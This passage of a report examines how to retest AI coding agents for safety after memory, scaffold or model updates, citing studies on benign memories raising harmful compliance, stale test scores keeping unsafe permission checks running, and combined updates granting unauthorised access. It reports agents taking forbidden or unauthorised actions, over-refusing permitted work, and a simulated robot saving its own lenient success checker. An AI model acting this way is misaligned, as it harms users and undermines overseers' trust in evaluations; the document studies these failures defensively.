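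Longer prompts can also disturb a model, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's rate was 51% with memories built up during use and 38% with the padding. The padding was not entirely neutral, because it restated the system instructions, and on the household test it made two models slightly safer than they had been at the start. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different control in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* They gave agents either harmless written procedures or unrelated text of the same length. The agents took unsafe actions on 53.4% of harmful requests when the procedures matched the task, 43.4% when the researchers chose the procedures at random, and 39.1% with the unrelated text.

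Zhao and colleagues propose that agents learn from stored experience how to act, but find almost nothing in it about when to refrain. In one household case, an agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved advice to locate and activate the key components of a task, and planned to do as asked. Annotators examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these cases to general habits of carrying out steps, or to actions, such as lighting something, that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, although each memory was harmless.

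On the household test, 18% to 39% of the unsafe changes, depending on the model, occurred instead because the memory helped the agent produce a correctly formatted plan. Those agents had previously failed to produce one rather than refused. A rising attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent has become more willing, more able, or both, and the company needs to count refusals separately to find out which.

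Deployed agents also receive harmful requests, so the researchers added experience from 50 such requests. Records of complying with the requests raised the attack success rate further. Records of refusing them, alone or mixed with records of compliance, held the rate down, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. A memory full of refusals would therefore look like a defect in a capability attribution. A company that deleted that memory to recover the lost performance could remove what was keeping the agent safe.

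All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and both environments were simulations, so the size of the effect in a current product is unknown. Later work, including experiments by Zhang, Shen and colleagues on five newer small models, has found an effect in the same direction.

### A separate attribution for each property

The company should run one attribution for each property that could change its decision. The coding agent has at least three such properties: how well it can break into systems, how often it refuses requests it should refuse, and how often it acts without authorisation. The company can reuse the same saved versions of memory, scaffold and model for each attribution and change only the test.

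Refusals take fairly little effort to measure, because many requests need only one answer each. Measuring the effect of removing each of the three parts takes four versions of the agent, so testing 160 requests per version produces 640 answers. The 95% confidence interval for a difference in refusal rates is about ±5 points when the rates are near 95%, and about ±11 points when they are near 50%. A test of this size would easily detect the losses in the table above but could miss a fall of 3 points.

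Testing for unauthorised actions requires a working environment with real tools, and a plain-text refusal test is a poor substitute. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave two small models identical prompts with and without tools. With tools, the models took a substantial number of forbidden actions on prompts they had refused in text. The test also needs to record what the agent accessed. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that agents seldom chose an obviously wrong tool and more often used a reasonable one on files or data they were not authorised to use.

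The properties can respond differently to the same change. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), models answered truthfully 83.5% of the time when prompted directly, 87.6% in a multi-agent scaffold, and 64.2% in a map-reduce scaffold. The multi-agent scaffold also slightly increased how often models chose "unknown" on a test of social bias. The company could not tell from either result whether the multi-agent scaffold makes an agent more likely to exceed its permissions.

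Even a safety attribution can identify the wrong part if the company removes the memory instead of restoring its earlier version. *Remembering More, Risking More* distinguishes how often memory supplies risky material from how often the agent acts on it. Suppose risky notes come up in 10% of tasks, and the agent acts on 2% of them with the April weights and 20% with the new ones. Violations rise from 0.2% to 2% of tasks even though the notes are the same. Wiping the memory would bring the rate to zero, which could lead the company to blame the notes, but restoring the April weights would bring it back to 0.2%.

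If the company can't run separate attributions, it can still use the capability result to add tests to a safety retest, but should never use it to remove any. If memory accounts for a large share of the capability gain, that is evidence that the agent relies on its notes, which is a reason to add harmful requests that will lead the agent to retrieve them. A small share for the weights is little evidence about refusals, so the company should still run the refusal tests on the new weights.

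### Capability attribution as a first filter

There is a reasonable case for testing first, or only, the parts that produced a substantial capability gain. The company often has the capability result already, and safety testers have limited time. Advice that helps an agent complete ordinary work can also help it complete harmful work, as the matched procedures did, and a part that has no influence on the agent's behaviour cannot make it less safe.

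Testing the parts credited with a gain first is sensible, as long as the others are tested too. Testing only those parts would have worked badly on the results published by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, who compared agents with and without harmless procedures in 15 pairings of model and safety test. On average, success on harmless tasks and unsafe actions on harmful requests both rose by 10.3 points, but the pairings with larger gains in success tended, if anything, to have smaller rises in unsafe actions. The correlation between the two increases, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.6, although much of it comes from one test. One model gained 1.5 points of success and took unsafe actions 16.4 points more often, while another gained 23.7 points with a rise of only 1.2. A rule that skipped safety testing wherever the gain was below 5 points would have skipped three pairings, including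 those with the third and fifth largest rises in unsafe actions.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 combinations of an agent and a method for turning experience into skills. The setting was harsher because half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious. Usefulness on harmless tasks rose in 15 combinations, and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17. So in at least two combinations, harm rose without a gain in usefulness that could have triggered a test.

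The filter works only if a part with no measured gain also leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. An average gain of zero can't establish this, because the part may help on some tasks and hurt on others. The company would have to compare the two versions task by task and include harmful requests, which would already be a small safety test.

The company would also need evidence that the filter works. It could run both attributions on every update for a while and count how often a part with little or no capability gain reduced safety. If this never happens in n independent updates, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is about 3/n. To get below the 0.25% threshold from the earlier cost illustration, the company would need about 1,200 updates without a failure, and by then it would have replaced most of the parts it had studied. If a miss would cost $200,000 instead of $20 million,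 the threshold would be 25%, and about a dozen updates without a failure would be enough.

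## Retesting only the changed part and keeping earlier results

Software engineers had to choose between partial and full retests long before AI agents existed. A large program's full test suite can take days to run, while developers may change a few lines several times an hour. Developers rerun existing tests, called regression tests, to check that what worked before still works. Choosing which of these tests to rerun is called regression test selection.

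In *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (1996), Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold call a method for choosing which tests to rerun "safe" if it picks every existing test that would give a different output on the new version. Developers don't know in advance which tests those are, so they pick all the tests that execute changed or deleted code, a larger group that must include them. If a developer changes how a payroll program calculates overtime, a test of holiday pay that never reaches the overtime code must give the same answer as before, so the developer can keep its old result.

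This certainty holds only if the developer has a record of the code that each test executes. Everything except the changed code, including the data and the operating system, must stay the same, and the same code must give the same output each time. The old result must also have been correct, and the test's expected answer must still be right.

### Why the guarantee fails for agents

The system prompt, tool descriptions and any retrieved notes all enter the model's context. If the company adds a line to the coding agent's system prompt, that line is part of the input in every test, and any outcome might depend on it. A safe method would therefore select the whole test suite to rerun. It would do the same after a weight update, because the model uses its weights to produce every word.

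Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose an agent solves each of 500 tasks 90% of the time, and the company runs the suite twice without changing anything. About 45 tasks will succeed in the first run and fail in the second. For the same reason, a log of one run doesn't show everything a test can reach. The agent may use a tool in November that it didn't use in April.

The guarantee still partly holds for code that acts outside the model's context. If the company fixes a bug inside a tool without changing the tool's name or description, the fix has no effect until the agent calls that tool. If the agent has never called the tool in dozens of runs of a test, the company can probably keep that test's earlier result. Something similar is true of a skill file that the agent opens only when needed, although the file's name and summary may always be in the context. For most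 other changes, the company has to predict which behaviours will differ, and it may be wrong.

### Choosing tests by behaviour

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, 2026) make such predictions with HarnessLens, a system that improves an agent's scaffold while the model's weights stay fixed. HarnessLens proposes one change at a time, tests it, and keeps or discards it. A company that already has updates to test could use just the testing procedure.

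Before any change, the agent attempts each of 30 tasks twice. A language model sorts the tasks by the user's goal, without seeing the results. In another session, a model lists the editable parts of the scaffold and the behaviours each could affect.

A behaviour here is a recurring pattern in which actions the agent takes, in what order and under which conditions. In further sessions, a model searches the logs for recurring failures and links each proposed change to a behaviour, to the runs that showed the problem and to the part of the scaffold that controls that behaviour. In one test, the agent answered questions by querying a database, and several of its failures came from how it handled questions about the highest or lowest value. One of the changes was an instruction on how to handle ties.

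HarnessLens applies the change to a copy of the scaffold and checks that it actually reaches the model. This rules out edits to files that the agent never loads, which could otherwise get the credit for a chance improvement. It then picks at least five tasks, of up to four kinds:

| Kind of task | Result before the change | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Failure | It directly calls for the behaviour that the change should improve |
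| Positive control | Success | It is linked to the evidence behind the change |
| Preservation | Success | It could expose damage elsewhere |
| Diagnostic | Failure | It helps to show how far the effect extends |

Every batch contains at least one conversion task and at least one task from the runs that prompted the change. If the change has broad effects, the batch includes tasks from more of the groups.

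The agent attempts each task twice with the old scaffold and twice with the new one, under the same limits and with matching random seeds where the test allows. For the first change, HarnessLens reuses the old scaffold's results from the preparation stage. A model session compares the two sets of logs without knowing what the change was. Another session then sees the change and judges whether it caused the differences. The change advances if this session attributes at least one improvement and no regressions to it.

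The change must then pass again on a second batch of tasks, at most two of which come from the first batch. The rest are tasks that the agent solved with the original scaffold and that HarnessLens has not yet used to check a change, preferably from groups that the first batch left out. These mainly reveal abilities the agent has lost because of the change. Both versions run again with fresh seeds, and this time the average score must also rise.

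HarnessLens counts each attempt at a task and each model session as one unit. With five tasks, checking the first change takes 20 units and confirming it takes 27. Two attempts at all 30 tasks with the new scaffold would take 60. A later change takes more units because HarnessLens also has to collect new results for the current scaffold. With six tasks, the two rounds take 65 units. On a suite this small, selecting tasks saves little unless a change fails early. Larger suites save more because the number of units depends on how many tasks are picked, not on the size of the suite. With 500 tasks, two attempts at each would take 1,000 units, compared with 65 for the selected tasks.

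Xu and colleagues gave HarnessLens 200 units, including the 60 initial runs. They compared it with three other systems that improve scaffolds. Those systems' settings allowed up to 300, 660 and 4,800 task runs. The comparison doesn't equalise the amount of computing, since a model session can be longer or shorter than a task run. All four systems worked with three existing scaffolds on four sets of tasks. HarnessLens raised average success on unseen tasks by 5.7, 3.1 and 4.2 percentage points in the three scaffolds, compared with 2.7, 0.7 and 2.5 points for HarnessFix, the best of the other systems.

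Those gains rest on one run per task, and most of the differences on individual sets are small. On the database questions, for example, one agent went from 27 to 33 correct answers out of 72, which chance could explain. How rarely a system accepted a harmful change matters more for retesting. HarnessLens never ended below the starting score, partly because it kept no change in five of the 12 combinations of scaffold and task set. The two systems with the largest budgets judged each change by its average score on a fixed set of tasks. They ended below the starting score in half of their 24 combinations, by about ten points at worst.

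The choice of tasks and the reading of the logs both seem to matter. When the researchers replaced the chosen tasks with fixed or random ones, HarnessLens made no gain on any of the three task sets. When they kept the chosen tasks but accepted any change that raised the average score, it improved on only one of the three.

In the recorded decisions, a rule based on the first batch's score would have accepted 10 of 19 changes, while HarnessLens accepted five. One change HarnessLens rejected had scored 50 points higher than the old scaffold on its batch, but the reviewing sessions could not trace any newly solved task to it. With only five tasks in a batch, a swing that large can happen by luck. Still, the reviewer was the same language model that ran the agent, and nobody tested how the rejected changes would have performed.

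When the company applies this method to a dangerous capability, it has to treat success on a conversion task as a warning sign. Suppose the November scaffold includes a new skill for diagnosing network faults. The conversion tasks would be hacking exercises that involve exploring a network and that the April agent failed. The preservation tasks would include requests that the April agent refused and the November agent should still refuse.

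The experiments included no tests of this kind. Because the method starts from what a change is supposed to do, it can easily miss unpredicted side effects, including ones that matter for safety. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, memories of harmless tasks made agents carry out more harmful requests, and a tester working from a list of intended behaviours would have had no reason to check for that. The company therefore needs a fixed set of safety tests that it reruns after every change, whatever its purpose.

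Weight updates are harder still, because they don't come with a list of the behaviours they change. All of these experiments kept the model fixed. The method also misses some compositional failures.

### Running a few tests from each group

In ordinary software, one newly failing test usually means that the change broke something. With an agent, a new failure may be due to chance, as the 45 failures in the earlier example were. An average over the whole suite can instead hide a real decline, because it can rise while the agent gets worse at one kind of task.

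*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) works at a level in between, with groups of similar tests. The old version of the agent attempts all 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. From its logs, CASPER calculates ten measures of how the agent worked, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often it edited the same file. An evolutionary search then sorts the faults into groups of five to about 20. It looks for groups in which the agent worked in a similar way and either solved nearly all the faults or failed at nearly all of them.

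After a change, the new version attempts one to four faults from each group. CASPER uses these runs to predict whether performance on each group has become worse, better or neither. It lists the groups that have probably become worse first, and within each category it puts those where the agent's way of working has changed most at the top. With 52 groups, this takes 52 to 208 runs instead of 500. Developers can then examine the groups at the top of the list in full.

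The researchers tried two model switches and two prompt revisions. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 raised overall success from 71.4% to 76.8%, but 7 of 52 groups got worse. One prompt revision raised success from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 groups got worse.

Muse and colleagues score an ordering by plotting the share of worsened groups found against the share of groups examined and measuring the area under the curve. They balanced the data so that half of the groups had become worse, so even a perfect ordering could not score above about 0.75. Random order scored between 0.40 and 0.45. CASPER scored between 0.47 and 0.61, 7.7% to 49.5% better than random order on the same change.

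These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the comparison uses the best of 12 variants of the method for each case. On the switch between Claude models, with three runs per group, the worst variant scored 0.37, below the 0.41 for random order. The definition of a worsened group is also loose, because any rise in the failure rate counts. A group in which the old version solved everything can only stay the same or get worse, so a single unlucky run marks it as worsened. Running the unchanged version again would have shown how often this happens.

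CASPER is most useful for deciding what to run first when the company plans to run everything eventually. If the company stops partway down the list, it may miss groups on which the agent has become worse. The measures also suit only software repair, and one of them compares the files that the agent edited with those in the known correct repair. Hacking tests would need different measures. With only 40 exercises and at least five in each group, the company would have at most eight groups and little to gain from ranking them.

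Grouping similar tests is also wrong for rare, serious events, because an average would dilute them. If the new version breaks into a system that the old one never could, or deletes a customer's data without permission, a single confirmed case is enough to act on.

### When old results go out of date

Whenever the company leaves a test out of a retest, it carries over the earlier result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* that carried-over results can keep an unsafe system running even when a safe one is available.

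In one experiment, language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that check a user's permission before acting. The aim was to make the checks more efficient without ever acting on a forbidden request or refusing a permitted one. The rewritten programs commonly stored a permission decision and looked it up again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. These programs passed all the initial tests.

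After eight rounds of editing, the researchers changed the authorisation rules. In one variant, a user's permission could now depend on a grant held by someone further up the chain. When that person lost the grant, the user's token kept its version number, so a program with the shortcut continued to act on a permission that no longer existed.

The system stored all its earlier programs with their test scores and used those scores to decide which one to run. In 22 of 48 separate runs of the whole editing process, it kept the same unsafe program through round 100, even though a correct program was already in storage. The unsafe program stayed because its score, earned under the old rules, was still the best.

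The researchers then continued each of the same 48 histories from round 20 to round 60 twice, once with the stored scores and once after retesting the stored programs under the new rules. They checked the final programs on the updated test suite and on independent tests that combined events in new ways, such as overlapping requests and longer chains of grants.

| | Stored scores | Refreshed scores |
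|---|---|---|
| **Updated suite: unsafe** | 22 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| **Updated suite: fully correct** | 7 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| **Independent tests: unsafe** | 25 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| **Independent tests: fully correct** | 6 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

Refreshing the scores removed most of the problem, but it could not reveal faults that the updated suite didn't cover. Three programs passed every test in that suite and still acted without permission. For the coding agent, rerunning the April tests in November would likewise miss any faults those tests don't cover.

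A pass can quickly become unreliable when the rules change. In a separate experiment, researchers took the latest program to pass the complete old suite in each of 72 histories and tested it under the new rules. Of these programs, 37 were still fully correct, 20 acted without permission and 15 made other mistakes. The original program, which looked up the permission for every request, was correct in all 72 histories. An old pass was therefore more reliable evidence for a program that made fewer assumptions.

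All 22 unsafe programs in the main experiment came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to err by refusing permitted work, but when the task involved Casbin, a real access-control library, it also produced unsafe programs that remained in use because of their stored scores. The programs were small, and the researchers knew the right answer to every request. They also announced the rule change at once, whereas a company might not hear for weeks that an outside service has changed its permission rules.

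The results went out of date because something outside the program changed. If the company compared its agent's memory, scaffold and weights before and after such a change, it would find no difference. Attribution could then give no reason to retest anything, even though the old safety results no longer held.

Retest results also have to affect which program is used. When Zhang and colleagues rechecked only the program that served as the starting point for the next edit, 22 of the 72 histories still ended with an unsafe program in use. Rechecking the program in use reduced that to zero on the updated suite and raised the number of tests per history by 23%, from 439 to about 541.

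In a further experiment, the system kept running the current program whenever that program and both proposed replacements failed. This accounted for all 346 unsafe selections that remained after full testing began. A company needs to decide beforehand what happens if a retest fails. It can go back to an earlier version if that version passes the current tests. If none does, it has to pause the agent or restrict what it can do.

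### A record for each result

Companies that build cars, aircraft and other dangerous machines already have to work out which evidence is still valid after a change. Many of them write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with test results and analyses as evidence. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes attaching to each piece of evidence a list of its inputs and their versions. If the list contains version 1.0 of a design and the current version is 1.1, software can mark the evidence as out of date.

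One example is a system that estimates the fuel level in heavy vehicles. An engineer simplifies the system's software by moving the tasks of one process into another. An earlier analysis had ruled out one way for the system to get stuck, but the list of inputs shows that this analysis used the old design, so someone should repeat it. The tool that checks the evidence only marks it as suspect, and an engineer decides whether it still holds.

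The same check can follow indirect dependencies. For example, a durability test may supply a component's failure rate for an analysis of what happens when components fail. That analysis then supports an estimate for the whole vehicle. If the durability test is out of date, so is everything that depends on it. Jaradat and colleagues did not build or test the tool, but programmers have long used the same principle to decide which files to recompile.

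For the coding agent, a record of one April result might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | The agent refused 152 of 160 requests for malware |
| Parts tested | Weights 4, scaffold 212, empty memory |
| Test materials | Request set 3, grading program 2 |
| Assumptions | The agent has no network access, and customers cannot add tools |
| Out of date if | The weights, system prompt or grading program change, the agent uses stored notes, or an assumption stops being true |
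| Decisions that rely on it | General release, monthly review of logs |

The entry for memory shows that the result doesn't cover the customer's copy with seven months of notes. The last row matters because the company may have based its access rules and monitoring on this result, and those decisions go out of date when the result does.

Version numbers work well for weights and scaffold but poorly for memory, because notes change so often that a strict rule would mark every result involving memory as out of date within a day. The company could instead record a more specific assumption, such as that the store contains no notes about network access or passwords, and scan for such notes. The result would then stay in use longer, but the scan may miss something, and notes that look harmless can also affect safety.

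The grading program belongs in the record because an error in it can spoil many results at once. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on self-improving robots, describes a simulated agent that saved its own program for recognising success. Of the 699 later attempts that this program marked as successful, 91% had failed.

One recommendation is to record the conditions under which each skill, monitor or piece of code last worked, because a date or a single confidence score can't show which assumption has failed. If those conditions still hold, a developer can reuse the item. Otherwise, the developer can adapt, retest or retire it.

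The company has much the same options for test results. If only the grading program has changed, for example, it can regrade the stored transcripts without rerunning the agent. If the weights have changed, it needs new runs. Luo and colleagues derive these recommendations from known failures, and no one has yet tested them over several generations of a self-improving robot.

Monitoring needs its own entries, because an alarm tuned on the April agent's logs may miss the November agent reaching the same harmful result by different steps. *Who Improves the Robot?*, another review of self-improving robots, makes this point about failure detectors and adds that raising an alarm's threshold to reduce interruptions can hide declining safety. After the agent changes, the company needs data from the new version to check the alarm.

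*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also warns about reusing the same tests. If the company picks updates partly by their results on the 40 hacking exercises, those results gradually stop being independent evidence. The record should therefore show which results influenced a decision about the agent, and the company should keep some tests that it never uses to make such decisions.

### When a narrow retest is enough

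Retesting only the changed part works only if that part affects the agent's behaviour in limited and traceable ways. A bug fix inside a tool usually meets this condition, and a new skill may meet it if the logs show when the agent loads it. A weight update or an automatic rewrite of the whole memory does not. Wider permissions don't either, because they could let the agent do more damage even if it has learned nothing new and refuses the same requests as before.

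The company also needs evidence that the part does not interact with the others on the property in question. An attribution of capability gains can't provide that evidence for refusals or unauthorised actions. *Who Improves the Robot?* is stricter and calls for evidence on the complete combination of parts before each release. A narrow retest can partly meet this standard if the company runs the chosen tests on the full November system rather than on the changed part under April conditions.

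Besides the tests it expects to change and the fixed safety tests, the company should rerun a random sample of the remaining tests, enough times to tell a real change from chance. If none of 300 randomly chosen tests has changed, the 95% upper limit on the share of changed tests among those remaining is about 1%. That may be good enough for ordinary coding quality, but it is far too weak on its own for a capability that could cause $20 million of damage, because one changed test out of hundreds might be the one that matters.

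Each earlier result that is kept needs an up-to-date record that includes its assumptions about outside services. Someone has to check those assumptions even when no part of the agent has changed. Any legal conditions for relying on an earlier assessment also apply.

Finally, the company needs a date or a number of updates after which it stops carrying results over. Let δ₁ be an upper limit on the chance that the first narrow retest misses a dangerous change, δ₂ the limit for the next one, and so on. Then, by a standard rule of probability that *Who Improves the Robot?* applies to physical accidents over many rounds of learning:

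P(at least one miss in K retests) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

The rule holds even if the misses are not independent. In the earlier cost illustration, a full retest was worth running once the chance of a miss exceeded 0.25%. If each narrow retest has up to a 0.01% chance of missing a dangerous change, the upper limit on the combined chance of a miss reaches 0.25% after 25 updates. That takes around 50 days at Claude Code's pace of about one release every two days. The accuracy of this calculation depends on the estimate for a single retest, and an estimate from the April agent may be out of date.

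## Combined changes and when to retest the whole system

Two updates can each pass a narrow retest and still be unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* illustrates this with an agent that controls access to bank accounts. The agent lets everyone in an authorised group use every account on its list. A prompt update adds Bob to the group, and a memory update adds a new account to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, because he must be in the group and the account must be on the list. Together, they give him access to an account that nobody meant him to use.

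A reviewer who read either update alone would find nothing wrong with it. Ablation results would also be confusing, because undoing either update stops the violation completely, which makes each one look like the whole cause.

### Failures that need two or three updates

The researchers searched for failures of this kind in updates that agents had produced from ordinary work. No attacker wrote any of them. The researchers used existing methods to generate lessons stored in memory, revised prompts, reusable skills and new tools. All the updates ran in the same scaffold and on the same model, Qwen3-32B, whose weights never changed.

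For each user request and each pair of updates, the researchers ran a panel of four configurations: neither update (00), only the first (10), only the second (01) and both (11). A panel was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and could still do the requested task with each update alone. The researchers counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and its action log showed that the violation depended on having both.

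They ran these panels on AgentDojo, which includes a simulated bank, on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of tools and risks, and on Agent Security Bench, which has ten specialist agents in fields such as law and medicine:

| Test | Panels | Eligible | Failures | Share of eligible panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
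| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

The researchers also tested updates three at a time, which takes eight configurations. A triple was eligible only if the agent was safe and useful in all seven configurations with fewer than three of the updates. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 eligible triples failed, as did 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench. Testing these updates only individually and in pairs would have missed all 18 failures.

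### Why these are not rates for real deployments

The researchers wanted to know whether such failures occur at all and did not try to estimate how common they are in use. The AgentDojo panels came from 60 versions of one request, which asked the agent to calculate a refund. The pool of updates contained one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool. Every pair combined that tool with one of the other ten updates, so all 22 failures involve the same tool. A different tool might have produced no failures or many more.

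Agent-SafetyBench had only 11 eligible panels, too few for a useful estimate. Even if the panels were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 2% to 52%. On Agent Security Bench, the researchers gave each agent one extra tool that could do serious damage, such as one that shuts down a system. They discarded in advance any set of updates in which a single update led the agent to use that tool. This screening helps explain why 91% of the panels there were eligible, compared with 26% on AgentDojo.

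Chance may account for some of the failures. If an agent broke a rule in 1.5% of runs regardless of its updates, about 1.5% of eligible panels would fail only in the fourth configuration, the same rate as on Agent Security Bench. Reading the logs gives some protection against this, but a company that copies the design should also run each configuration several times.

The rate in a real deployment could be lower, because each panel makes both updates available for the same request, which might rarely happen in ordinary use. It could also be higher, because an agent with seven months of notes has far more than two updates that could conflict.

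### The cost of testing every combination

Suppose that an agent has 20 stored states in each of three components: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. A state here is one version of one item, such as a note or a tool. A combination takes one state from each of two components or one from each of all three, so the number of combinations is:

3 × 20² + 20³ = 1,200 + 8,000 = 9,200

One new note then adds 20 combinations with a prompt or skill, 20 with a tool, and 20 × 20 = 400 with both, for a total of 440. Running the company's 40 hacking exercises once on each combination would take 17,600 runs and cost about $7,700 to $73,000, at the $0.44 to $4.14 per task given earlier. A full retest cost $50,000 in the earlier illustration.

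The true number is even larger, because the formula leaves out combinations within one component, such as two notes that the agent retrieves together. There are 570 such pairs among the 60 states. The formula also assumes a fixed model, so the company would have to run all 9,200 combinations again after a weight update.

### Covering many combinations with few tests

Software testers partly solve this problem with combinatorial testing, which depends on how many conditions must be true at once for a program to fail. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the fault needs two conditions, so a tester who tries every pair of settings will find it.

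*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier reviews of other software. None of the failures required more than six conditions to trigger it. In 109 medical device recalls with enough information to judge, testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws.

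Pairwise testing covers every pair of input values at least once, and it needs relatively few tests because each test contains many pairs. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ possible settings, but Kuhn and colleagues mention a tool that covers every pair in 180 tests. Covering every combination of four values would take around 20,000 tests. Testers call such a set a covering array. In an example from SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, 13 tests cover all 960 three-way combinations of ten on/off settings.

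For the coding agent, with an old and a new version of each part, four of the eight possible configurations cover every pair:

| Test | Memory | Scaffold | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | New | New |
| 2 | New | Old | Old |
| 3 | Old | New | Old |
| 4 | Old | Old | New |

Swapping "new" and "old" throughout the table also covers every pair, but it leaves out the configuration in use, which has all three new parts. The company should therefore start with the current configuration and choose the other tests to cover the remaining pairs.

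The savings are greater with more states. In the example with 20 states in each component, 400 configurations cover all 1,200 pairs. A new note needs only 20 more configurations, each combining it with a different prompt or skill and a different tool. With 40 exercises per configuration, that is 800 runs instead of 17,600.

Pairwise testing finds a three-way failure only if one of its tests contains all three states. The 20 configurations for a new note include only 20 of its 400 three-way combinations. Pairwise tests sometimes miss bugs in ordinary software too. In a planning program for a NASA spacecraft, they found more than 80% of two kinds of bug but only about half of two others. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends covering combinations of four to six values and warns that even this can't guarantee that every defect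 will be found.

Kuhn and colleagues' argument also requires that each input have few distinct values and that failures not depend on complicated sequences of events. Agents rarely meet these conditions, because their notes are free text and their success often depends on the order of their actions. Testers usually handle a large range of values by grouping similar ones and testing one from each group, but two notes that look alike can affect an agent differently. According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial methods for neural networks produce varied tests but do not predict how an interaction will change the model's behaviour.

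One part can also hide a failure caused by others. The Claude Code bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning involved the product's context management, the API and the model's extended thinking. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic struggled to reproduce it because an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The code had passed human and automated reviews and end-to-end tests, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Two changes that pass together in one configuration may therefore fail in another.

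### Testing the assembled scaffold after each change

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to decide what to edit and a test of the whole scaffold to decide whether to keep the edit. The system, Safety Harness Evolution, makes an agent's scaffold safer without changing the model. It works on four parts: the system prompt, a set of safety rules, a memory of failures that earlier edits did not fix, and a policy on tool use.

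After a failure, a language model reads the log, identifies the part or parts responsible and edits only those. In one case, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app, and the agent tried to install one when it should only have recommended some. The language model traced the failure to two parts. It added rules against obtaining apps on a user's behalf, and it added a check to the tool policy to catch false claims that the agent had installed something.

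SHE then tests the complete edited scaffold on 15 tasks, each under normal conditions and under five kinds of attack. It runs each of these 90 cases twice and keeps the edit only if the safety score rises and the score for useful work does not fall. After 20 rounds of editing, attacks on other tasks succeeded 5.5% of the time on average, down from 8.6%.

Qu and colleagues then restored the original version of one part at a time. The attack success rate rose by 0.9 points with the original rules, 1.5 with the original prompt, 1.8 with the original tool policy and 2.2 with the original memory. These increases add up to 6.4 points, about twice the total improvement of 3.1, which suggests that the edited parts reinforce one another. The differences are small, so chance may have contributed to each. If the pattern is real, testing each edited part alone with the original versions of the others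 would have understated their combined effect.

SHE judges edits by total scores, so it can keep an edit that fixes three failures and causes a new, severe one.

### How the approaches compare

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* compares SHE with HarnessLens, which tests each change on small batches of chosen tasks, and with a new method that checks combinations near the latest change.

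The new method keeps a map of which stored states might affect one another. When an update arrives, the method looks at states within three links of the new state and proposes combinations that include it. A small language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the system tracks which states appear in each decision. Once every state in a remaining combination has appeared in the same decision, the system checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

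The researchers applied each approach to the eligible panels, which contained 43 pairwise failures across the three tests. The ranges below show the lowest and highest figures among the tests:

| Approach | Failures remaining | Test runs per update | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 43 | None | None |
| Safety check on every action | 1 | None reported | 80.5 to 139.5 |
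| Whole scaffold (SHE) | 12 | 260 to 1,200 | 77.1 to 137.8 |
| Targeted tests (HarnessLens) | 14 | 114 to 320 | 17.4 to 33.8 |
| Combinations near the change | 3 | 82 to 185 | 19.8 to 32.5 |

On AgentDojo, SHE used 1,200 test runs per update and left 6 failures, while HarnessLens used 114 and left 8, so the extra runs made little difference there. The new method left 2 failures. It checked only 20% to 34% of the agent's actions, depending on the test, so it added much less time than checking every action.

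Several features of the comparison favour the new method. Its inventors ran the comparison themselves, and they tried three settings for the distance on the map using AgentDojo, one of the tests on which they report results. The safety checker applied the same criterion that the researchers used to grade the agent, whereas a company may not have a checker that matches its own definition of harm so closely. HarnessLens aims to improve task success and includes no special tests for safety.

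The two approaches with the fewest remaining failures also differ from a retest in that they watch the agent during use and block individual actions, while SHE and HarnessLens decide beforehand whether to accept an update. The comparison therefore doesn't show that retesting only the combinations near a change would find 40 of 43 failures. The company could still use such a map to choose which combinations to test first, and could add checks during use for actions it can't undo. Neither step would help with a combination missing from the map.

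### What a whole-system test can miss

SHE left 12 failures even though it tested the whole scaffold. A test can reveal an interaction only if one of its tasks activates all the parts involved. A note becomes active when the agent retrieves it, and a skill when the agent loads it. A line in the system prompt, however, may apply to every task. The company could run its full assessment on the agent with both banking updates and see no violation because no task has Bob ask for the new account.

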